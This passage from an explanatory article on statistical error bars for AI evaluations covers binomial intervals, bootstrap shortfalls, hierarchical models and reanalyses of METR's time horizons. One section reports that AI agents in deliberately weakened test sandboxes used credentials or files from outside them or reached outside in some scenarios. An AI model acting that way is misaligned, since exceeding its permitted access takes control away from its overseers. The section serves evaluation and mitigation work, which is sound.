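The Wilson interval instead uses the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. It contains every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). Solving that quadratic gives the two limits:

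[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With no failures, the interval runs from zero to z²/(n + z²).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities rather than a normal approximation. For x failures in n items, its lower limit is the failure rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. Software computes these limits as the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). If there are no failures, the lower limit is 0%, and if every item fails, the upper limit is 100%. For independent items, coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate. It is usually higher than 95%, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

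A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the updated distribution after x failures in n tests is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). The 95% interval, called a credible interval, runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. If the prior and the model are right, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside this interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. The 1s in the formula act like one imaginary failure and one imaginary success added to the data. Anglin applies the same idea to a bootstrap by adding an invented person with one correct and one incorrect label.

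The table compares the resulting 95% intervals for the failure rate, in percent.

| Result | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 15 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 20.4 | 0 to 21.8 | 0.2 to 20.6 |
| 1 failure in 20 | 0 to 15.0 | 0.9 to 23.6 | 0.1 to 24.9 | 1.2 to 23.8 |
| 0 failures in 300 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1.26 | 0 to 1.22 | 0.01 to 1.22 |
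| 1 failure in 300 | 0 to 1.00 | 0.06 to 1.86 | 0.01 to 1.84 | 0.08 to 1.84 |

The three alternatives give similar upper limits, all well above the bootstrap's, so using any one of them matters much more than which one a tester picks. Because the Bayesian interval cuts 2.5% off each end, it excludes a rate of exactly zero even when there were no failures. A one-sided bound avoids this problem. For 0 failures in 300, the one-sided Bayesian bound is 0.99%, nearly the same as the exact bound.

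### How badly the bootstrap does on small suites

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the coverage of these methods in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation behind the textbook interval. They were worried about a shift toward small, specialised benchmarks. MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, the AIME mathematics exam has 15 problems, and some categories of FrontierMath, a set of about 300 research-level problems, have fewer than three. Good items are expensive. For example, the 510 labelled contracts in the CUAD benchmark cost an estimated $2 million.

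The simulation drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, it generated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Even with 100 items, the normal approximation's nominal 95% intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, built from 10,000 resamples each, also fell well short of 95% coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one.

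When a model scores exactly 0% or 100%, the interval has no width and always misses the true accuracy. If all true accuracies are equally likely, so are all possible scores from 0 to n, and a share 2/(n + 1) of the simulated suites has one of these two extreme scores. That share is 50% with three items, 18% with ten, 6.5% with 30 and 2.0% with 100. With 100 items, the normal approximation's coverage is about 94.4% when those suites are excluded, so they account for roughly three quarters of the shortfall. This is a strong argument against the bootstrap for a model that gets nearly everything right or wrong, but a weak one for a model that scores 60% on 100 items. It is also compatible with the near-nominal coverage that Indeed found for a model with 70% accuracy.

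The design also favors the Bayesian method. A 95% credible interval has 95% average coverage if the true values come from the analyst's prior, as they did in the main experiments. In further simulations, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior but generated models that were mostly good or mostly bad. Bayesian coverage was then generally no worse than that of the normal approximation and often better, an encouraging but more modest result. The Wilson interval's good performance is harder to attribute to the design, because that interval doesn't use a prior.

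Bowyer and colleagues show that Bayesian methods can be as convenient as the bootstrap for nonlinear metrics, as long as the metrics are computed from a few counts. For the F1 of refusals, each item belongs to one of four cells: warranted refusals, unwarranted refusals, harmful requests answered and harmless requests answered. The tester adds one to each cell's count and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution (the beta distribution's extension to several categories). The tester then draws 2,000 sets of cell probabilities from this distribution, computes F1 for each set, and takes the interval from the percentiles of those F1 values. For another metric, the tester only has to replace the F1 function. In their simulations, these intervals had close to nominal coverage, and bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

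The loop looks much like a bootstrap, but the added ones give every cell some probability, even if it is empty. Four counts are not enough for average cost or a value read off a fitted curve. For those metrics, the tester has to write down a probability model for the full data, which the bootstrap doesn't require.

### Comparing two models on the same items

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) reports a wider set of simulations. It was released with evalstats, a Python package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. The simulations covered right-or-wrong results, continuous scores from 0 to 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. Some of the data were synthetic, including awkward cases such as scores that are mostly zero. The rest were small random subsets of real benchmark results, with the score on the full benchmark treated as the true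 value.

The study covered percentile, studentized, BCa, Bayesian and smooth bootstraps, and nearly all gave intervals that were too narrow. When two models answered the same right-or-wrong items, no version of the bootstrap reached nominal coverage for the difference between them, even with 100 items. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals on suites of fewer than 100 items. The smooth bootstrap was a partial exception. It adds a little random noise to each resampled value, so it can produce values that are not in the data. It reached nominal coverage on continuous scores and ratings, but its intervals became too wide as the suite grew.

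Paired comparisons are hard for the bootstrap, as a small example shows. Suppose models A and B take the same 50 items and get the same result on all but four, which only A gets right, so A leads by 8 points. Because there is no item that only B gets right, the resampled lead is never negative. The percentile interval runs from 2 to 16 points, which looks like a significant win for A. But if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

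For this case Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary item that only A gets right and one that only B gets right. If a and b are the real numbers of such items, let q_A = (a + 1)/(n + 2) and q_B = (b + 1)/(n + 2). The interval for A's lead is:

(q_A − q_B) ± z√([q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²]/(n + 2))

In the example, it runs from −1.3 to 16.7 points. The tester can't yet rule out that B is the better model.

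Bowyer and colleagues had recommended a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. It represents the two models' results on each item as a pair of correlated normal variables and estimates their correlation along with the two accuracies. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than this method, and it ran much faster. It also did not deteriorate beyond about 125 items, as the Bayesian method tended to. The paired simulations used 300 replicates, so the coverage estimate for any one setting has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Small differences between methods in the worst setting are therefore weak evidence, but the bootstrap's shortfall across settings is harder to explain by noise.

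Both studies favor the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. For averages of continuous scores, Arawjo recommends a t interval calculated on the log-odds scale, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1. The package reports no statistics for suites with fewer than 15 items. It also has methods for many simultaneous comparisons, where small suites cause more problems.

### Models for clustered results

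The simple formulas assume independent items, and a Wilson interval on ten questions per passage is too narrow for the same reason as an item bootstrap. Bowyer and colleagues extend the Bayesian approach with a beta-binomial model. Each cluster t has its own success rate θ_t, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ:

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The number of successes among the cluster's items is then binomial with rate θ_t. The parameter d controls how much clusters differ, and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d). All clusters have nearly the same rate when d is large, while each cluster almost always passes or fails as a whole when d is close to zero.

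Fitting the model takes four steps:

1. Draw many pairs of θ and d from their priors.
2. Calculate how probable the observed cluster totals are under each pair.
3. Resample the pairs, using those probabilities as weights.
4. Read the interval for θ off the resampled values.

This method resamples candidate explanations of the data and keeps the data fixed. In simulations with few items, it was the only method tested that had the right coverage at all suite sizes. Coverage from clustered standard errors was too low. However, the comparison left out the small-sample corrections from the previous section, such as the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, and it again drew the true values from the analyst's own priors.

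Hierarchical Bayesian regression extends this to evaluations with several levels and several causes of variation. Suppose an evaluation runs an agent repeatedly on tasks from several families, with and without step-by-step reasoning. A simple model for the chance of success on one run is:

log-odds of success = α + β × (1 if reasoning is on, 0 if not) + u_family + v_task

α sets the baseline and β is the effect of reasoning. u and v measure how much easier or harder each family and each task is than average. The model assumes they follow normal distributions with standard deviations τ_u and τ_v, which are estimated from the data. Software then generates thousands of plausible sets of parameter values, and the tester uses these sets to compute an interval for β, a family's success rate or the overall average.

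Families share information through τ_u, which is called partial pooling. If families behave alike, the estimated τ_u is small and a family with only three runs gets an estimate close to the overall average. The more families differ, the larger τ_u is and the more each family's own results count. Partial pooling is useful when an evaluation is too expensive to run many times. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, introduced a framework for such models with this situation in mind.

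A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with ordinary confidence intervals, the item bootstrap and the cluster bootstrap. It used question-answering benchmarks and one agentic benchmark, on which it also tested the methods with little data. The ordinary intervals and the item bootstrap, which ignore the hierarchy, gave biased estimates that could make models look significantly different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the hierarchy, but its point estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

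That result concerns the stability of estimates, which is different from coverage. Partial pooling is designed to make estimates more stable, but a method that always reported an effect of zero would be perfectly stable too. The complaint about shifting point estimates also applies only partly to the bootstrap, because the tester chooses which estimate to bootstrap. If a small sample contains more tasks from easy families, a regression with a term for each family can partly adjust for the mix, which a plain average can't. A tester could get that adjustment without a Bayesian model by fitting an ordinary regression and bootstrapping its coefficients by cluster.

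The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a more reserved conclusion in its report AI 800-3. It used real and simulated benchmark data to compare generalised linear mixed models, the family these regressions belong to, with simpler methods that don't use regression. Well-specified mixed models gave similar accuracy estimates to the simpler methods but estimated uncertainty more efficiently. On this evidence, regression is unlikely to change the score much when a tester has plenty of data.

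### Priors, wrong models and estimates pulled toward the average

The best-known objection to Bayesian intervals is that they depend on the prior. The choice among reasonable priors matters little when there are many failures and many passes, but with zero failures it still matters even in large suites. For 0 failures in 15, the one-sided bound is 17.1% under the uniform prior and 11.8% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that puts more weight near 0% and 100%. For 0 in 300, the bounds are 0.99% and 0.64%. Both bounds shrink as the suite grows, but the uniform prior's stays about one and a half times as high.

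An informative prior has a much bigger effect. A developer who believes that failures happen about once in 1,000 prompts might start from a Beta(1, 999) distribution. The same 300 clean prompts then give an upper bound of 0.23%. Compared with the uniform prior, this prior in effect adds 998 imaginary prompts without a failure. That could be legitimate if the belief comes from earlier tests of a very similar model, but readers should know that most of the evidence came from elsewhere. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the error bars reflect the benchmark results. For a safety claim, the Clopper–Pearson bound is easier to defend because nobody has to agree on a prior.

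Priors that look harmless can also contain strong assumptions. The beta-binomial model of Bowyer and colleagues gives d a Gamma(1, 1) prior, which implies a median ρ of 0.59, higher than Miller's figures implied for any of the three real benchmarks. If the prior overstates the correlation, data from hundreds of clusters will correct it, but data from ten may not, and the interval could then be considerably too wide.

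The regression's assumption that task difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale may also be wrong. An agent might instead have almost no safety failures on most tasks and fail almost every time on a few that share some trigger. A bell curve fits that pattern poorly, and an interval that depends on the curve can be badly off even with a lot of data. The cluster bootstrap makes no assumption about how the differences between clusters are distributed. NIST acknowledges that mixed models rely on more assumptions than regression-free methods, but adds that they offer some ways to check those assumptions. One common check is to simulate new suites from the fitted model and see whether features of the real suite, such as the number of tasks on which every run failed, are typical of the simulations.

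Partial pooling creates a specific problem for safety testing. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts overall, but on 3 of the 10 prompts in one category. A beta-binomial model with d = 20 (ρ of about 0.05) estimates that category's failure rate as:

(3 + 20 × 0.02) / (10 + 20) = 11.3%

A reader who sees 11% rather than 30% may decide that the category can wait. The adjustment is reasonable because the worst-looking category out of many usually ranks worst partly because of bad luck, and its rate tends to fall when someone tests it again. If the categories are like random draws from one population, the adjusted estimates are more accurate on average across all categories. But for a category that is different in kind, such as a new jailbreak that the model's training never covered, the adjustment moves the estimate in the wrong direction, and the interval can miss the true rate much more than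 5% of the time.

More data reduces the pull, so the same formula gives 25.3% for 30 failures in 100 prompts. After 3 failures in 10, it is sensible to test that category further and, in the meantime, to publish the raw counts next to the adjusted estimate.

### Two models that break out of a sandbox equally rarely

Rare failures can leave a comparison unresolved even on a suite that looks large. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 along with results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

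On a suite of 500 scenarios, the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% would be a single scenario. With 1,000 independent scenarios per model, the Wilson intervals would be 2.2% to 4.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 2.4% to 4.6% for Opus 5.5. The interval for the difference would extend about 1.5 percentage points either side of the observed 0.2 points. Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better than another. With uniform priors, the probability that Mythos 5.2 has the lower true rate would be only about 60%.

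To find how many scenarios would separate the two rates, set the half-width of the 95% interval for the difference equal to the gap:

n = 1.96² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.002² ≈ 59,500

If the observed gap stayed at 0.2 points, the interval would only just exclude zero with 59,500 independent scenarios per model. A study of that size would have only a 50% chance of a significant result if the true gap were 0.2 points, because the observed gap would be smaller than the true one half the time. An 80% chance requires about 121,600 scenarios per model. Because the published rates of 3.1% and 3.3% are rounded, the observed gap could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the figure of 59,500 could be as high as 238,000 or as low as 26,000.

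Running both models on the same scenarios would reduce the number of scenarios required if the models tend to fail on the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the requirement falls by half, to about 30,000. Scenarios that share a template increase the requirement through the variance inflation described earlier.

At these sample sizes, Wilson, Bayesian and bootstrap intervals are nearly identical, so a better method can't resolve the comparison with Opus 5.5. The difference from Mythos 5 is much easier to detect, because 30 scenarios per model would usually be enough to tell 3% from 39%. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, is therefore easy to support if the comparison is with Mythos 5, but very hard to support if it is with Opus 5.5.

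Testers can get more information per scenario by also measuring a more common behaviour that precedes the rare one. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. The evaluation measures reaching outside the sandbox separately from any misaligned behaviour that follows. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, and about 170 independent scenarios per model would be enough to detect a difference between a rate of one fifth and a rate of one third with 80% probability. However, the common behaviour is only a proxy for the harmful one, since a model could reach outside more often yet do less harm once there.

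Successful safety measures make failures rarer, so their rate is harder to estimate. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple changes to how developers deploy the models reduced reaching outside by up to 96%. A 96% reduction would lower a 25% rate to 1%. A test of 100 independent scenarios would then show no cases 37% of the time, and in those cases the bootstrap would again return an interval of [0, 0].

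## The case that the largest errors lie outside the items, tested on METR's time horizons

Cluster bootstraps, Wilson intervals and Bayesian models all start from a finished table of grades, and none can fix a wrong grade. Some evaluators think the biggest errors are ones these methods cannot correct, such as a grader passing bad answers, a task having the wrong difficulty label, or an analyst fitting a curve of the wrong shape. The same mistake affects every resample, so the interval can shift with the estimate without getting wider.

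The larger the outside error is relative to the standard error, the less often the interval contains the true value. For a normally distributed estimate, an outside error of one standard error cuts the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to 83%. Two standard errors cut it to 48%, and three to 15%. Adding items shrinks the standard error but not the outside error, so coverage falls as the suite grows.

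METR's time horizon is a good test of this view. It depends on automatic grading, human completion times as difficulty labels, and a fitted curve, so all three kinds of error can enter. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it measures new models, links to the raw data and analysis code. Several people have redone the analysis with different assumptions.

### How METR computes a time horizon and its interval

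A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the model usually finishes much faster.

The current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail.

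For a task of length t, METR models the chance of success as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon h is the task length at which this probability equals one half, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each AI model by weighted maximum likelihood. Each task has weight 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore has a total weight of 4, instead of the 16 it would have if every task had weight 1, which keeps it from dominating the fit.

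The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

h_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. This slope is so shallow that the curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks.

METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, then tasks, then runs. It recomputes the family weights and refits the curve for each resample, and uses the percentile interval of the resulting horizons as the error bar. Double counting of run-to-run noise, the usual complaint against the hierarchical bootstrap, should matter little here because there isn't much such noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of pairings of an AI model with a task, all the runs had the same result.

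Three things stay fixed throughout: each task's recorded human time, each run's pass or fail, and the formula for the curve.

### Why the intervals grow wide and lopsided near the ceiling

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit, and the upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate. Earlier intervals had extended about a factor of two in each direction. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

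The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Estimating it well requires tasks on both sides of that point, including many that the model usually fails. Few tasks in the suite are that hard for a strong model, so a handful of long tasks determine the slope of the curve, and the estimated crossing depends on that slope.

A simplified example shows why the uncertainty is mostly upward. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and the only other tasks in the suite take 16 hours. The curve through the two points gives these horizons:

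| Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 hours |
| 35% | 6.8 hours |
| 45% | 11 hours |
| 55% | 26 hours |
| 65% | 150 hours |

If the success rate on 16-hour tasks starts at 45%, a loss of 20 percentage points divides the horizon by 2.4, while a gain of 20 points multiplies it by 13. With only ten independent tasks of that length, the standard error of the success rate is about 16 points, so a bootstrap will produce many resamples near each extreme.

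Opus 4.6 came even closer to the suite's ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the near-saturated suite and adds that METR more often has to guess how long humans would take on long tasks. The upper limit is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it depends entirely on the logistic formula holding where there are no data. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

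Up to this point the bootstrap works as it should. Long tasks are scarce, and the interval is wide because of it.

### An error that shifted every resample

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The code had maximised the log-likelihood minus a penalty on β², a standard technique called regularisation that pulls a fitted slope towards zero. METR had not meant the penalty to have a practical effect, but it made every curve somewhat too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon for strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

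Anyone could have run a million resamples without finding this error, because each refit would have included the same penalty.

Alexander Barry described the correction that month in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a sensitivity analysis for METR. He also looked for other modelling choices that might matter as much, including the shape of the curve. The logistic formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail even trivial ones. Failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as failing one with a predicted rate of 50%. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve overall, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

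Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, had pointed to a similar misfit in the other direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the curve below the observed success rates for shorter tasks.

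Barry tried about a dozen alternatives. Some kept the logistic curve but capped success at 99.5% or made every AI model share one slope. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimised squared error, or dropped the formula and smoothed the observed success rates. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Across recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

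Barry compared the fits by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared-slope logistic curve had the lowest error on both measures. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours, compared with 12 hours from the official method. Several other curves had almost as little error, so the comparison is a modest reason to prefer the lower figure.

### How long the tasks really take people

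Barry worries most about the human times. Tasks with several successful attempts show how much people's times differ. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts lowers the first factor to about 1.6. But METR's model treats all the recorded times as exact.

Random errors in the task-time labels can bias the horizon estimates instead of canceling out. Suppose a model could do every task under four hours and none longer. If some three-hour tasks are labeled eight hours and some six-hour tasks are labeled two, the model's success rate will appear to fall gradually instead of dropping sharply at four hours, and the estimated 80% horizon will be too short. For models near the top of the suite, the estimated 50% horizon also tends to be too long, because the tasks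 with the longest labels are disproportionately ones whose times METR overestimated.

Nobody can remove the noise to see what happens, but it is easy to add more. Barry used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which works in three steps:

1. Add random errors to the task lengths, with λ times the variance of the noise already there, and refit the curve. Repeat for 200 noisy datasets at each level of λ.
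2. Fit a trend of the form exp(kλ) to the ratio of the new horizon to the original one.
3. Extend the trend back to λ = −1, which stands for data without noise.

This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is fragile. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on single datasets ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. Barry therefore couldn't rule out any true correction between 0% and 60%. A cruder check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

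In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) took a more direct approach in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons. This made the confidence intervals 14% wider. If the error in the human times is independent of the error the bootstrap already counts, and the widths are on a logarithmic scale, the human times add about 30% to the bootstrap's variance. That is worth including, but it is clearly less than the variance the bootstrap already counts.

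Resampling can't detect an error that all the tasks share. For example, METR's contractors may be slower than the experts a reader has in mind. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is as big as the whole bootstrap interval used to be. Success in the formula depends only on t/h, so if every recorded time is 2.3 times too long, every fitted horizon is also 2.3 times too long and the curve fits the data equally well.

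Some shared errors come from choices about definitions. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. But someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28–47%. Kwa notes that replacing the geometric mean of several human times with the ordinary mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

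These choices raise horizons, while most of Barry's alternatives lower them. For Opus 4.6, a 36% cut followed by a 28–47% rise would leave the horizon 6–18% below its original value. Nobody has fitted both corrections together, so the actual combined effect could be different.

### Why the trend survives

METR uses horizons mainly to track how fast AI is improving, which it expresses as a doubling time. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A constant factor can't affect them, since multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the trend line without changing its slope.

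Even an error that grows with task length has little effect on the estimated doubling time over the full range of tasks. Kwa points out that the task lengths in the original paper span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the recorded times were right for the shortest tasks but increasingly too long for longer ones, reaching twice the true time for the longest, that would add one false doubling to 13 real ones, an error of about 8% in the doubling time.

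Recent progress covers a much shorter stretch of the range. If the best horizon rises from 2 to 16 hours, METR will count three doublings. But if the tasks labeled 16 hours really take 8, and the 2-hour labels are correct, there were only two doublings, and the true doubling time is 50% longer than reported. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that humans haven't attempted most of the longer tasks, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

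The long-run trend therefore deserves more confidence than either the horizon of a single model or a claim of recent acceleration.

### Is the choice of tasks still the largest error?

Barry ran all these checks looking for errors outside the items, but still concluded that the main source of uncertainty is which tasks are in the suite, and that the results of reasonable alternative analyses generally fall inside the bootstrap interval. This is a serious objection to the view that the largest errors lie outside the items.

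METR's change of task suite supports this claim. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, so the shifts may not be due to the new tasks alone, but three of these four are larger than the 20% from the regularisation mistake.

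Barry's comparison of public and private tasks gives another example. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, so a developer could have trained on them. Removing those tasks changed most 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from four open-ended AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0–50% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%.

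Whether this drop is sampling variation depends on its cause. If Opus 4.6 had memorised solutions, its passes would be misleading in every resample. If it is good at that kind of task, the drop is sampling variation, which the bootstrap already includes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry considers skill the more likely explanation.

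The different results for Opus 4.6 compare as follows. The shared-slope figure is worked back from Barry's noise-adjusted one.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
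| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min |
| METR's 95% bootstrap interval | 5.3 h to 66 h |

Each alternative alone gives an estimate well inside the interval. But nearly all of them lower the estimate, and together they bring it down to about the lower limit. Using private tasks with the noise correction gives an estimate almost exactly at that limit, and two of Barry's other curves give estimates slightly below it, at 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes.

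An interval can also contain the corrected estimate and still have coverage well below its nominal level. If the lower half of the distribution is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the lower limit is 1.96 standard errors from the estimate, and the 36% noise correction is a shift of about one standard error. The corrected estimate is then well inside the interval, but a bias of that size would reduce coverage from 95% to about 83%.

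Barry's claim also covers only a narrow kind of task choice, because the bootstrap can only draw from families that METR built. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and resampling the software suite would not reveal that gap.

### A stretch where longer tasks are hardly harder

The October reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found a case where the choice of curve moved estimates outside METR's intervals. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible rising curve f:

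log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

α measures the ability of one AI model, while β and f are the same for all 26 models in the data. Barry had tried flexible curves too, but fitted a separate one to each model. Sharing one curve lets all 26 models' results determine its shape.

Nguyen and Fithian also built a fuller version using item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's abilities and questions' difficulties together. This version gives each task a hidden difficulty that depends on f, on the task's family and on a random effect specific to that task. It also allows runs of the same task to be correlated.

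The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat: tasks in that range that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold jumps.

The flat stretch also makes the horizon more uncertain. The analyst finds a horizon by converting ability to human time, and where f is flat, a small change in ability corresponds to a wide range of times. If f rises a quarter as fast as usual, the same uncertainty about ability makes the horizon's interval about four times as wide on a logarithmic scale. METR's logistic curve can't represent this flattening of f, so its bootstrap will tend to understate the uncertainty there.

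Six models from the GPT-4 era had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes on METR's chart. The new curves changed these estimates substantially and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. But for the strongest models, the new curves nearly coincide with a shared-slope logistic curve, so this error does not undermine Barry's conclusion about Opus 4.6.

The evidence for the bend is fairly good. Nguyen and Fithian held out whole task families, and both of their statistical models predicted the held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. For most individual AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes from the 26 AI models taken together.

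They also plotted the abilities α without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart seems to measure relative ability on this suite very well, but its labels in minutes seem less reliable. This fits with ErnestScribbler's finding that the trend is more robust than the horizons.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) describes a further ambiguity in the 80% horizon. "80% success on one-hour tasks" could mean an 80% chance of solving a one-hour task of average difficulty, or an average success rate of 80% across all one-hour tasks. These differ because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

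Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty, and difficulty varies among one-hour tasks with a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. Its average success rate across all one-hour tasks is about 70%, because hard tasks lower the average by more than easy ones raise it. The 50% horizon is the same whether it is defined by the chance of success on a task of average difficulty or by the average success rate, which is one reason to prefer it.

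### Longer tasks with fewer measured times

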